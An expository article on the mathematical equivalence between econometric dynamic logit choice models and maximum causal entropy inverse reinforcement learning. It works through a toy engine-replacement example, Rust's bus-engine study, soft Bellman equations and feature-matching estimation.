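# The correspondence between dynamic logit choice models and maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning

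## What are the two fields trying to infer, and from what data?

Dynamic logit choice models and maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning are two methods for inferring what people want from a record of what they did. The first comes from econometrics and is a kind of dynamic discrete choice model, which describes someone who looks ahead, repeatedly picks one of a few actions, and knows things about the payoffs that the analyst does not. The second comes from machine learning, where inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Economists account for the irregularity of real choices by adding hidden random shocks to the payoffs, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped but skewed. Machine-learning researchers instead select the most random behaviour that reproduces certain averages in the data. These different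 assumptions lead to the same choice probabilities and the same recursive equation for the value of being in a given situation.

Researchers in the two fields make these inferences for different reasons. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of both literatures, uses the Danish car market as an example from economics. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied too little for economists to estimate the effect of a cut directly from past data. They therefore estimated buyers' preferences under the existing tax and computed how buyers would behave under other taxes. In robotics, nobody knows how to write down the reward for scrambling an egg, but a researcher can infer one from human demonstrations and then train a machine to maximize it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026)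 gives more examples from both fields, including workers choosing between job offers, physicians choosing treatments and expert pilots flying helicopters.

### The common set-up

Both fields start from a Markov decision process, a model of sequential choice with states, actions, a transition law, rewards and a discount factor. The running example is an engine that is either good or worn (the two states). Each month its owner keeps it or replaces it (the two actions). The rewards are costs, so none is above zero.

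| State this month | Action | Reward | State next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Keep | 0 | Worn |
| Good | Replace | −2 | Good |
| Worn | Keep | −1 | Worn |
| Worn | Replace | −2 | Good |

The last column is the transition law p(s′|s,a), which gives the probability of next month's state s′ given this month's state s and action a. In the example those probabilities are all zero or one, but in most applications the next state is uncertain. The process is "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the engine came to be worn. The reward r(s,a) is the payoff for the current month alone. The discount factor β, here 0.9, sets how much future payoffs count today. A cost of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes next month and about 0.35 if it comes in ten months.

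A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The owner's aim is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. Searching over whole futures would be hopeless in any sizeable problem, and the Bellman equation avoids it by defining the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that may follow:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + β Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

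where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The expression in brackets is the choice-specific value Q(s,a), the reward of taking action a now plus the discounted expected value of acting well afterwards. The best action in a state is the one with the highest Q. For β below 1 the equation has exactly one solution, and a computer can find it by brute repetition: put any guess for V into the right-hand side, take the result as the new guess, and the largest error shrinks by at least the factor β each time.

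If the owner never replaces the engine, a worn engine costs 1 every month, so V(worn) = −10. A good engine costs nothing this month and is worn the next, so V(good) = 0.9 × (−10) = −9. Replacing the engine in either state would give −2 + 0.9 × (−9) = −10.1, which is worse than keeping it. The values −9 and −10 therefore satisfy the Bellman equation, and the best policy is never to replace, though the margin for a worn engine is only 0.1.

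### Running the problem backwards

An analyst in either field has to reverse that calculation and infer rewards from behaviour, which is called the inverse problem. Kang describes the data as a fixed log of triples, each consisting of a state, the action someone took in it, and the state that followed, with no record of rewards. An entry for the engine might read "worn, replaced, good".

The analyst can estimate the transition law from the log, which records how states follow actions, provided the decision maker's beliefs about what will happen match what does happen, an assumption economists call rational expectations. Economists also commonly fix the discount factor in advance. That leaves the reward function, which researchers often restrict further by writing it as a weighted sum of features, known functions of the state and action. For the engine, one feature could equal 1 when the owner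 keeps a worn engine and 0 otherwise, and another could equal 1 when the owner replaces the engine and 0 otherwise. The true weights are then −1 and −2, and the analyst has two numbers to find instead of four.

Behaviour alone is much easier to estimate. With enough data, the analyst can estimate the policy by counting how often owners replace the engine in each state. Economists call work that stops there reduced-form, and machine-learning researchers call it imitation learning, a parallel that Rawat and Rust draw. But if the price of an engine halves, these frequencies may not predict what owners will do, because they describe owners who faced the old price. With an estimated reward function, the analyst can change the weight on replacement and solve the decision problem again to predict the new behaviour. Such a prediction under changed conditions is called a counterfactual. It depends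 on having recovered the right rewards, which is hard because many reward functions imply the same policy.

Much of the difference between the two literatures is vocabulary. The terms below correspond closely, and most of the pairs appear in a longer glossary for economists in Rawat (2026), *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*.

| Econometrics | Machine learning | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
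| Flow utility, per-period payoff | Reward | r |
| Conditional choice probability | Policy | π |
| Structural parameter | Reward weight | θ |
| Choice-specific value function | Q-function | Q |
| State transition law | Transition kernel, dynamics | p |
| Multinomial logit | Softmax | |
| Structural estimation | Inverse reinforcement learning | |

The two fields use some of the same terms differently, which causes more confusion than their differences in vocabulary. Economists usually use "policy" to mean a tax or a regulation, which is part of the environment in which people choose. In machine learning, and from here on, it means the chooser's own decision rule. Rawat notes a similar difference in how the fields treat the discount factor. Economists treat it as a fact about a person's patience, while reinforcement-learning researchers often tune it to make an algorithm work well. "Reward"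 and "utility" also differ in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the programmer supplies the reward for the algorithm to maximise, whereas economists try to infer utility. IRL is the branch of machine learning that tries to infer the reward.

### Harold Zurcher's buses

The engine example is a simplified version of a study that economists still use to teach these models. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) examined the decisions of Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Zurcher supplied records on 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985, with monthly odometer readings for each bus and a diary of every component the workshop repaired or replaced. Rust estimated the model on the 104 most recently acquired buses, which gave 8,156 monthly observations. The state was mileage since the last engine replacement, divided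 into 90 bands of 5,000 miles. Each month, Zurcher could either continue normal maintenance or install a new or rebuilt engine.

Rust had figures for the cost of replacing an engine but not for how running costs rose with mileage. Some running costs, such as the goodwill lost when a bus breaks down with passengers aboard, are not recorded in any accounts. He set out to infer running costs from the timing of Zurcher's replacements, and called this the "inverse" of the usual exercise in operations research, which derives the best maintenance rule from known costs. He also wanted to predict how many engines the company would buy at other prices. He could have learned little about this by regressing replacements on price, because engine prices had hardly changed.

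Zurcher replaced engines in the newer buses about 57,600 miles sooner on average than those in the 1975 buses, even though they cost about a quarter more to replace. According to the fitted model, he did so because he believed that monthly maintenance costs rose by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles on the newer buses, compared with $1.70 on the 1975 buses. Counting replacements could have revealed the pattern, but not this reason for it.

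The evidence that Zurcher looked ahead is weaker than the study's standing might suggest. Rust compared a discount factor of 0.9999 with one of zero, under which Zurcher would consider only the current month's costs, and concluded that the data clearly rejected zero. For the 1975 buses, the test gave a p-value of 0.053. Ferrall (2021), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, rebuilt the data set from the raw files, found about ten monthly observations that fell into a different mileage category, and got 0.078. The model solutions replicated almost exactly. The evidence was stronger in Rust's other samples (0.029 for the newer buses), but Ferrall cautions that some of those conclusions might also change with the recoded data. The evidence for forward-looking behaviour in the 1975 group therefore falls short of the usual 5 per cent standard, though this does not count against the method.

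### Why a perfect optimiser cannot fit the data

Rust's first version of the model, which had mileage as its only state, could not explain the replacement records. Any Markov decision process has, barring exact ties, a single best action in each state, so the model implied that Zurcher would keep every engine below a certain mileage and replace every engine above it. In the records, mileage at replacement ranged from 82,400 to 387,300, which is incompatible with any single threshold.

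The toy engine has the same defect in a starker form. Under the rewards given above, the owner never replaces the engine, so the model assigns probability zero to any log that contains even one replacement. If the replacement cost is low enough to make replacing a worn engine the best action, any log that contains even one month in which the owner kept a worn engine has probability zero instead. At a replacement cost of exactly 1.9, the two actions tie in the worn state and any mixture of them is optimal, so the model doesn't predict how often the owner does either. Estimation usually means searching for the rewards that make the observed log most probable, so the analyst is left with nothing useful to maximise. Rust called this statistical degeneracy and observed that it affects most models in decision theory.

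Rust objected that solving the model as it stands and then adding random errors to the predicted actions is inconsistent, because the analyst would first assume that the agent optimises and then that it departs from the optimum at random. The randomness has to enter the decision problem itself, and there are two established ways to do this.

Economists attribute the randomness in choices to information that the agent has and the analyst lacks. Each month, every action carries an extra payoff, or shock, which can be positive or negative and which only the agent sees. For instance, replacing an engine costs more than usual in a month when all the service bays are full. The agent sees the shocks before choosing, adds each one to the choice-specific value of its action, and takes the action with the highest total, so the choice isn't random from the agent's side. Two owners with equally worn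 engines can act differently because their shocks differ. An analyst who assumes a distribution for the shocks can calculate the probability of each action. If the shocks are Gumbel and independent across actions and months, the result is the dynamic logit model.

Machine learning solves this problem without hidden information, by making the policy itself random. It adds to the reward a bonus for entropy, a measure of randomness that is zero when one action is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The best policy then gives some probability to every action and more to those with higher values, so any log of feasible actions has positive probability. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) assumes that the agent follows such a policy. Maximum causal entropy IRL derives a policy of the same form differently, by finding the most random policy whose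 feature averages match those in the data.

Kang notes that when the scale of the shocks equals the weight on entropy, the two accounts cannot be distinguished using a log of states and actions. In the toy engine example, with both set to 1, the owner replaces a worn engine about 41 per cent of the time under either account.

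## Why do hidden shocks and an entropy bonus give the same behaviour?

In the same decision problem, the economists' agent with hidden shocks and the machine-learning agent with an entropy bonus both choose each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/σ), the multinomial logit or softmax formula. Here σ is the scale of the shocks for the first agent and the weight on entropy for the second.

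In the proof, solving either problem for a single state gives the same two formulas. The equation linking the states has only one solution, so the agents also have the same Q.

### Choosing with hidden shocks

In Rawat and Rust's version, the payoff from action a in state s is r(s,a) + ε(a), so the shock is added to the reward. Economists call this additive separability. The second assumption, conditional independence, is that one period's shocks affect the next period's state and shocks only through the agent's action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities* (2017) states this condition as a requirement that any dependence between one period's shocks and the next period's arises only through the next observed state. The third assumption is that the shocks are independent Gumbel draws, one for each action, with mean zero and a common scale σ.

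The engine's owner knows both the state s and the current shocks ε, so the Bellman equation has to cover both:

V(s,ε) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + ε(a) + β Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

where V(s′) is the average of V(s′,ε′) over next month's shocks. Conditional independence matters here. If this month's shocks carried news about next month's, the last term would depend on ε as well. As things are, it depends only on s and a, and adding r(s,a) to it gives an ordinary choice-specific value Q(s,a). The owner simply takes the action with the largest Q(s,a) + ε(a).

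Two quantities remain to be found: the average size of the largest total, and how often each action has it. Both are easy to calculate for Gumbel variables. A Gumbel variable X with location m and scale σ satisfies

P(X ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−(x − m)/σ))

A Gumbel distribution with location m and scale σ has mean m + γσ, where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577, and its standard deviation is about 1.28σ. A shock with mean zero therefore has location −γσ. Adding the shock to Q(s,a) gives the total for action a, which has location m(a) = Q(s,a) − γσ.

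The largest total is below x exactly when every total is below x. Since the shocks are independent, the probability of this is the product of the separate probabilities, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents:

P(largest total ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x/σ) Σ exp(m(a)/σ))

This is again a Gumbel distribution with scale σ, now with location σ log Σ exp(m(a)/σ). Taking its mean cancels the terms in γ and leaves the value of the state before the owner sees the shocks:

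V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ)

The log-sum-exp replaces the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation. It is always larger than the largest Q, because the owner sees the shocks before choosing and can switch to another action when its shock is large enough.

To find how often action k wins, consider the chance that it wins with a total of about x. This is the density of k's own total at x times the probability that all the other totals are lower, which works out as

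(1/σ) exp(m(k)/σ) exp(−x/σ) P(largest total ≤ x)

The density of the largest total at x is the same expression with Σ exp(m(a)/σ) in place of exp(m(k)/σ). The ratio of the two does not depend on x, so it is the probability that k wins:

π(k|s) = exp(Q(s,k)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ)

Because this ratio is the same at every x, knowing which action has the largest total gives no information about how large that total is.

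### Choosing with an entropy bonus

The other agent maximises the expected discounted sum of r(s,a) + σH(π(·|s)), where the entropy H of a set of probabilities q is −Σ q(a) log q(a). *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (2024) calls the discounted sum of the H terms the discounted causal entropy. It measures the randomness of the actions in each state but not the randomness of the environment, which the agent should not be rewarded for. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) gives two reasons for adding such a bonus, neither of which concerns hidden information: it smooths the decision problem and encourages exploration.

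In a single state, the agent chooses probabilities q(a) that sum to one and maximise

Σ q(a) Q(s,a) − σ Σ q(a) log q(a)

The constraint enters through a Lagrange multiplier η, multiplied by 1 − Σ q(a). Setting the derivative with respect to each q(a) to zero gives

Q(s,a) − σ log q(a) − σ − η = 0

Solving for q(a) gives exp(Q(s,a)/σ) times a factor that is the same for every action. The probabilities must sum to one, so that factor is 1/Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ), which gives the softmax rule. This maximum is unique because entropy is strictly concave. The marginal gain in entropy from raising an action's probability grows without bound as that probability approaches zero. It therefore exceeds any finite difference in Q, so every action gets positive probability.

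Taking the logarithm of the softmax rule gives −σ log q(a) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s,a′)/σ) − Q(s,a), where the sum runs over all actions a′. Substituting this into the objective cancels the Q terms and gives the same state value as before, V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ). Kang gives both derivations in full for σ = 1.

### The hidden payoff equals the bonus

The two calculations could agree by coincidence, but a further identity shows where the entropy comes from. The winning total averages V(s) whichever action wins. If action a wins, the total is Q(s,a) plus its shock, so the average shock in those months is

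E[ε(a) | a chosen] = V(s) − Q(s,a) = −σ log π(a|s)

Every shock has mean zero before the owner chooses, but the owner tends to choose actions whose shocks are high. A rarely chosen action needs a very favourable shock to be chosen, so its average shock when chosen, −σ log π(a|s), is large. Weighting each action's average by how often the owner chooses it gives −σ Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is σH(π(·|s)). The entropy bonus therefore equals the owner's average payoff from shocks that the analyst cannot see.

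The equality also holds for policies other than the best one. Suppose the owner had to choose actions with given frequencies q(a) but could decide in which months to take each. The shocks could then contribute at most σH(q) on average. To see this, give each action an artificial value of σ log q(a) and add its shock. By the log-sum-exp formula, the largest total averages σ log Σ q(a) = σ log 1 = 0. No rule can do better than always taking the action with the largest total, so for any rule with these frequencies, Σ q(a) σ log q(a) plus the average shock of the chosen action is at most zero, which means that the average shock is at most σH(q). Always taking the action with the largest total reaches that limit and, by the softmax formula, produces exactly the frequencies q(a). An owner who uses the shocks as well as possible therefore ranks policies in the same order as an agent who receives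 an entropy bonus.

### Why there is only one solution

So far the formulas agree for a given Q, but each agent's Q depends on its own future values. Substituting the log-sum-exp into the definition of Q gives both agents the same recursion, the soft Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ p(s′|s,a) σ log Σ exp(Q(s′,a′)/σ)

where the first sum runs over next states and the second over the actions available there. If the equation had several solutions, the two agents might settle on different ones.

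We can rule out a second solution by comparing two guesses for Q that differ by at most Δ for every state and action. Each exponential in one guess lies between exp(−Δ/σ) and exp(Δ/σ) times its counterpart in the other, so the same bounds hold for their sums. Taking logarithms and multiplying by σ shows that the log-sum-exps differ by at most Δ. Averaging over next states cannot increase this difference, the rewards cancel, and discounting reduces it to at most βΔ. The right-hand side leaves any solution unchanged, so the largest difference D between two solutions would satisfy D ≤ βD, and D must be zero because β < 1. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a solution exists and repeated substitution converges to it, as with the ordinary Bellman equation.

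Distance here has to be measured as the largest difference over all states and actions. Rawat and Rust state the matching property of the ordinary Bellman operator for Euclidean distance, but that distance can grow. For example, if two states both lead to the first, and two guesses for V differ by 1 in the first state only, applying the operator once makes the guesses differ by β in both states. The Euclidean distance between them goes from 1 to β√2, which is about 1.27 for β = 0.9.

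Because the two agents have the same Q-function, they have the same policy. The probability of any sequence of states and actions is the product of the initial state's probability, the policy's action probabilities and the transition probabilities, so both agents generate the same distribution of sequences. This equivalence theorem holds for every reward function, whether or not it fits a particular data set.

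Mai and Jaillet (2020) stated the equivalence for infinite-horizon problems in *A Relation Analysis of Markov Decision Process Frameworks*. They credit the finite-horizon case to *Learning Large-Scale Dynamic Discrete Choice Models of Spatio-Temporal Preferences* (Ermon, Xue and colleagues, 2015), a study of migratory herders in East Africa. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* calls the equivalence a folk theorem and also traces it to that study.

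### The engine with σ = 1

For the engine, the soft Bellman equation reduces to two equations in two unknowns:

V(good) = log[ exp(0.9 V(worn)) + exp(−2 + 0.9 V(good)) ]

V(worn) = log[ exp(−1 + 0.9 V(worn)) + exp(−2 + 0.9 V(good)) ]

If we start from zero and substitute repeatedly, 66 passes guarantee an error below 0.005. The solution is V(good) ≈ −4.04 and V(worn) ≈ −4.74, which gives the following choices.

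| State | Action | Q | Probability | Average shock when chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Keep | −4.27 | 0.797 | 0.227 |
| Good | Replace | −5.64 | 0.203 | 1.596 |
| Worn | Keep | −5.27 | 0.591 | 0.526 |
| Worn | Replace | −5.64 | 0.409 | 0.895 |

A reader can check the worn state by hand. Keeping is worth −1 + 0.9 × (−4.74) ≈ −5.27, and replacing is worth −2 + 0.9 × (−4.04) ≈ −5.64. Their exponentials are about 0.00514 and 0.00356. The logarithm of their sum is −4.74, and the exponential for replacing is 0.409 of the sum.

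Based on the recorded costs, replacing a good engine is a poor choice, so the owner does it only when the shocks strongly favour it. When the owner does replace one, the shock to replacement averages about 1.6. The choice is closer when the engine is worn, and the shocks then add about 0.676 a month to the owner's payoff on average. This equals the entropy of the policy in the worn state, which is just below the two-action maximum of log 2, or about 0.693.

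These values are much higher than the −9 and −10 of the version without shocks, although the recorded costs have not changed. Rawat and Rust show how to split Q into a part from observed rewards and a part from the shocks. Splitting V(worn) the same way gives −10.97 from recorded costs and 6.23 from the shocks. Never replacing would give −10 from recorded costs, so the owner accepts nearly one extra unit of recorded cost to be able to respond to the shocks. The numbers are the same for the machine-learning agent, except that the 6.23 comes from the entropy bonus.

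Looking ahead also affects the choices. If β is zero, the model becomes the ordinary multinomial logit model of a single choice, as van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) point out in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. The owner would then replace a worn engine about 27 per cent of the time instead of 41 per cent, because he or she would ignore the benefit of having a good engine next month.

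### The mean and scale of the shocks

The two values are equal only when the shocks have mean zero. Economists' models sometimes use Gumbel shocks with location zero, which have mean 0.577σ. Kang shows that a nonzero mean μ adds βμ/(1 − β) to every Q. This leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because the added amount is the same for every action in a state. With μ = 0.577 and β = 0.9, each Q in the table rises by about 5.19, and V(worn) rises from −4.74 to about 1.03.

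Kang's result concerns problems that never end. If the owner could sell the bus and end the problem, only keeping it would bring further shocks with mean μ. A positive μ would then make selling less attractive, so the mean would affect behaviour. In problems with an exit, the shocks must have mean zero for the two models to match with the same rewards.

The scale σ does affect behaviour, but an analyst cannot separate it from the size of the rewards. Dividing the soft Bellman equation by σ gives an equation with scale one in which r/σ replaces r. An owner with shocks of scale 10 and costs of 10 for running a worn engine and 20 for replacing one would therefore behave exactly like the owner in the table. Van der Laan and colleagues follow the usual practice in both fields and set the scale to one, so they measure rewards in units of σ.

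This convention makes it hard to compare estimates between people. If the estimated reward for replacement is −2 for one group of owners and −4 for another, the second group may dislike replacement twice as much, or it may dislike replacement equally and have shocks half as large. An analyst who knows from outside information that replacement costs the owner $2,000 can equate an estimate of −2 with that amount, so that each unit is worth $1,000, and convert the other rewards at the same rate.

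### From no shocks to nothing but shocks

With the rewards held fixed, σ controls how closely the choices follow them.

| σ | Replace a good engine | Replace a worn engine | V(good) | V(worn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −9 | −10 |
| 0.01 | below 10⁻⁴⁷ | 0.00005 | −9.00 | −10.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.226 | −8.77 | −9.74 |
| 1 | 0.203 | 0.409 | −4.04 | −4.74 |
| 10 | 0.462 | 0.487 | 57.24 | 56.71 |

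As σ approaches zero, the soft values approach the ordinary ones. With n actions, the log-sum-exp is at least the largest Q and exceeds it by at most σ log n. Over an infinite discounted horizon, the soft values therefore exceed the ordinary ones by at most σ log n/(1 − β). For the engine at σ = 0.1, this bound is 0.69, and the actual difference in the worn state is 0.26. The probability of the best action also tends to one, unless there is a tie. How small σ must be for the best action to dominate depends on the margin between the actions. For a worn engine the margin is only 0.1, so the engine is still often replaced at σ = 0.1.

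As σ grows, the rewards have less influence on the owner's choice, which approaches an even split. The values increase without limit because the owner picks the better of two shocks each month, and the shocks grow with σ. Rawat and Rust say that the policy tends to the uniform one, which is true when every state offers the same number of actions, as here. If replacing the engine led to a state with ten options and keeping it led to a state with two, the agent would still favour replacement at any large σ, because ten options allow more entropy than two or, in the economists' terms, because the best of ten shocks is better on average than the best of two.

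The same equation has a practical use when the reward is known and the aim is to train a machine. Q-learning is an algorithm that estimates Q from experience, one step at a time, without knowing the transition law. It works only if the machine keeps trying every action in every state, and a machine that always takes the action with the highest current estimate will not. According to Rawat and Rust, Haarnoja and colleagues (2017) dealt with this by adding the entropy term to the reward, in a method called soft Q-learning. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, a simple version adjusts its estimate as follows:

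new Q(s,a) = old Q(s,a) + α [ r + βσ log Σ exp(Q(s′,a′)/σ) − old Q(s,a) ]

The step size α shrinks over time. For any given Q, the first two terms in the brackets average to the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation, so the estimates move towards its solution. Rawat and Rust report that the method converges with probability one to the softmax policy. Exploration is guaranteed but can be very rare in practice. At σ = 0.01, a machine following the optimal policy would replace a good engine less than once in 10⁴⁷ months.

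Soft Q-learning computes a policy from known rewards, which is the forward counterpart of the inference problem. Given the rewards in the engine example, it would produce the table above, and solving the shock model would give the same numbers.

### The assumptions behind the proof

The proof uses the following assumptions, some of which matter more than others.

| Assumption | Use in the proof | Effect if it fails |
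|---|---|---|
| Shocks add to the reward | The owner compares Q(s,a) + ε(a) | The softmax formula no longer follows |
| Shocks carry no news about later states or shocks | Q depends only on s and a | The equivalence breaks |
| Shocks are Gumbel, independent across actions, with one scale | Gives the log-sum-exp and the softmax rule | The bonus is generally no longer Shannon entropy |
| Shocks have mean zero | Makes the two values equal | Only values shift, unless the agent can leave the problem |
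| Shock scale equals entropy weight | Makes the two formulas the same | The same reward gives different policies |
| β is below 1 and rewards are bounded | Gives a single Q | There may be no finite solution, or several |

The proof still works if the shocks are larger in some states than in others, provided the weight on entropy varies between states in the same way. A difference in scale between actions within a state is a more serious problem, because a sum of Gumbel exponents with different scales does not simplify. Other distributions, including those with correlated shocks for similar actions, raise the separate question of which bonus should replace entropy.

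Serial correlation in the shocks is probably the most likely way for the assumptions to fail in data on people. Suppose that the workshop's bays, once full, tend to stay full for several months. An owner who kept a worn engine last month may have done so because the bays were full, and they are probably still full now. That owner is less likely to replace the engine this month than one whose engine has only just become worn. But both engines are in the state "worn", and the probabilities in the logit and entropy models do not depend on past actions, so both models give a replacement probability of 0.409 for each engine.

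An analyst can test for this in the log by checking whether last month's action helps predict this month's after accounting for the current state. Lasting differences between owners would produce the same pattern, so a positive result is not conclusive. The simplest remedy is to record whether the bays are full and include that in the state, which leaves only short-lived influences in the shocks. When the analyst cannot observe the cause, Rawat and Rust point to methods that allow for correlated shocks. Some simulate the shocks' possible histories, and others integrate over them, which Rawat and Rust describe as still burdensome. These methods keep the hidden shocks but do not yield the simple softmax formula, and the entropy model has no ready counterpart to them.

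A wrong assumption about the distribution of the shocks is harder to detect. Mai and Jaillet prove that models with general random rewards form a strictly larger class than models with Gumbel shocks, but they also note that the Gumbel and entropy models can produce any policy with a suitable reward function. If the engine's true shocks were normally distributed, an analyst could still find rewards for the Gumbel model that exactly reproduced the owner's two replacement probabilities. The error would show only when the rewards or the transition law changed and the normal and Gumbel models predicted different responses.

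## Is matching feature averages the same as maximum likelihood?

The equivalence theorem assumes the reward is known. An analyst who has only a log of choices must estimate it, and the two fields use different criteria. Economists choose the reward weights that make the logged choices most probable. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) introduced maximum causal entropy IRL, which instead matches the model's feature averages to those in the log. The optimization problem it starts from contains no reward.

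Matching feature averages is equivalent to maximum likelihood when transitions are deterministic and the likelihood gives month t the weight β^t. Economists instead maximise a likelihood that gives every month the same weight, so the two fields use different estimators for the same model. With enough data, both estimators recover the true reward weights if the model is right, but they can disagree if it is wrong.

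### The entropy problem

The feature averages are discounted counts. For each feature f, the analyst adds up β^t f(s,a) over the months of each log, then averages the totals over all logs. If many owners start with good engines and behave as in the σ = 1 example, the counts are 3.58 for keeping a worn engine and 3.27 for replacing an engine. The weights β^t add up to 10 when β = 0.9, so months in which owners replace the engine carry about 33 per cent of the total weight.

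Writing F(k) for the observed count of feature k, the problem is to choose the policy π that maximises the causal entropy

H(π) = E[ −Σ β^t log π(a_t|s_t) ]

subject to E[ Σ β^t f_k(s_t,a_t) ] = F(k) for every feature k, where both expectations assume that the agent follows π.

Many policies can satisfy such constraints. If the analyst matches only the replacement count of 3.27, the owner might replace worn engines often and good ones never, or treat both alike. The entropy criterion selects a replacement probability of 32.7 per cent in both states, because that count alone does not show that the state matters. Rawat and Rust describe this as choosing the policy least committed to structure that the data do not require. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also mention a game-theoretic justification. Suppose an adversary may pick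 any true distribution consistent with the averages, and a forecaster's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the outcome. The maximum-entropy forecast minimizes the worst-case expected loss.

### How the multipliers become reward weights

Attaching a Lagrange multiplier θ(k) to each constraint gives

L(π,θ) = H(π) + Σ θ(k) ( E[ Σ β^t f_k(s_t,a_t) ] − F(k) )

where the outer sum runs over features. Collecting the terms that depend on the policy turns this into

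L(π,θ) = E[ Σ β^t ( r(s_t,a_t) − log π(a_t|s_t) ) ] − Σ θ(k) F(k), with r(s,a) = Σ θ(k) f_k(s,a)

For fixed θ, the expectation is exactly what the agent with an entropy bonus maximises when σ = 1 and the reward is r. The solution is therefore the softmax rule with the soft Bellman equation, and the multipliers are the reward weights. The largest value of L for a given θ is

g(θ) = V(s_0) − Σ θ(k) F(k)

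where V is the soft value under θ, averaged over starting states if they vary. The dual problem is to minimise g. For each fixed policy L is linear in θ, and the largest of many linear functions is convex, so g has no false minima in which a search could get stuck.

The derivative of g with respect to θ(k) is the predicted count of feature k minus the observed count. The policy also changes with θ, but it already maximises L, so a small change in the policy has no first-order effect on L. At the minimum of g, the derivatives are zero, so the predicted and observed counts match.

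Gleave and Toyer point out that the original problem is not convex in the policy's probabilities, so the standard theorems do not guarantee that solving the dual solves it. However, solving the dual does solve the original problem whenever g has a minimum. Let θ* be the minimising weights and π* their softmax policy, which maximises L at θ* and satisfies the constraints. For any policy that satisfies the constraints, the multiplier terms vanish and L(π,θ*) equals H(π), so no such policy has more entropy than π*. The function g may have no minimum. If no owner in the log ever replaced an engine, minimising g pushes the weight on replacement towards minus infinity, as maximum likelihood also would.

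### The algorithm

Starting from any guess for θ, the algorithm repeats three calculations:

1. The backward pass solves the soft Bellman equation for the current weights and computes the softmax policy.
2. The forward pass starts from the initial states, follows the policy and the transition law month by month, and adds up the predicted discounted feature counts.
3. The gradient step adds α × (observed count − predicted count) to each weight, where α is a small step size.

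With both weights at zero, the engine's owner replaces it half the time in either state, and the predicted counts are 2.25 for keeping a worn engine and 5.00 for replacing. The observed counts are 3.58 and 3.27, so a step with α = 0.1 moves the weights to 0.13 and −0.17. The weight on keeping a worn engine now has the wrong sign, because an owner who replaces so often rarely has a worn engine to keep. As the weight on replacement falls, worn engines become more common in the predictions, and later steps push the weight on keeping them below zero. The search ends at −1 and −2, the only pair that reproduces both counts.

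Each step requires solving the decision problem again, with a known transition law. Rust's nested fixed point algorithm for maximising the likelihood has the same structure. Its outer loop searches over reward weights, and its inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation for each candidate set of weights.

### Why the entropy has to be causal

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart and colleagues (2008) had earlier maximised the entropy of whole trajectories, which is the entropy of the actions plus the entropy of the transitions. If transitions are deterministic, the transition entropy is zero and the 2008 and 2010 versions agree. Otherwise, a policy can raise the trajectory entropy by choosing actions with unpredictable outcomes. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the transition entropy "bonus entropy" and warns that it draws policies towards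 the most random regions of the environment.

In a deterministic, undiscounted problem, the trajectory version makes the probability of each feasible trajectory proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Gleave and Toyer show that extending this to random transitions by multiplying by the transition probabilities models a risk-seeking agent, using an example in which a shortcut may lead to a bad state.

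The problem can be large even in a single choice. Suppose an agent can take a certain payoff of 0 or a gamble that pays 2 or −10 with equal probability, for an average of −4. Under causal entropy, the softmax rule uses the average, and the agent gambles 1.8 per cent of the time. Under the extended trajectory formula, the certain payoff has weight 1, winning has weight 0.5 × exp(2) ≈ 3.69, and losing has weight 0.5 × exp(−10), or about 0, so the agent gambles 79 per cent of the time. The formula also implies that the agent wins more than 99.999 per cent of its gambles, as if it could choose the outcome as well as the action.

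Fixing the odds at one half while still rewarding trajectory entropy gives a milder bias. The agent receives a bonus of log 2 for the gamble's randomness, so it takes the gamble 3.5 per cent of the time, about twice as often as under causal entropy. In the dynamic logit model, the agent averages over next states before choosing, so only the causal version corresponds to that model.

### The likelihood that matches feature counts

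With σ = 1, the softmax rule gives log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Substituting the definition of Q, the log-probability of the choice in month t is

log π(a_t|s_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + β E[V(s_{t+1})|s_t,a_t] − V(s_t)

If transitions are deterministic, the expectation is simply V(s_{t+1}). Now multiply by β^t and add up the months. The term β^{t+1}V(s_{t+1}) from one month cancels the term −β^{t+1}V(s_{t+1}) from the next, so the sum telescopes, and for an endless log

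Σ β^t log π(a_t|s_t) = Σ β^t r(s_t,a_t) − V(s_0)

The average of the right-hand side over logs is Σ θ(k)F(k) − V(s_0), which is −g(θ). Maximising this weighted log-likelihood is therefore the same as minimising the dual. The gradient of the log-likelihood is the observed minus the predicted discounted feature counts. Gleave and Toyer obtain the same gradient and call the weighted quantity a discounted likelihood. They note that this quantity is not a true probability when β is below 1, because action probabilities raised to the power β^t no longer sum to one.

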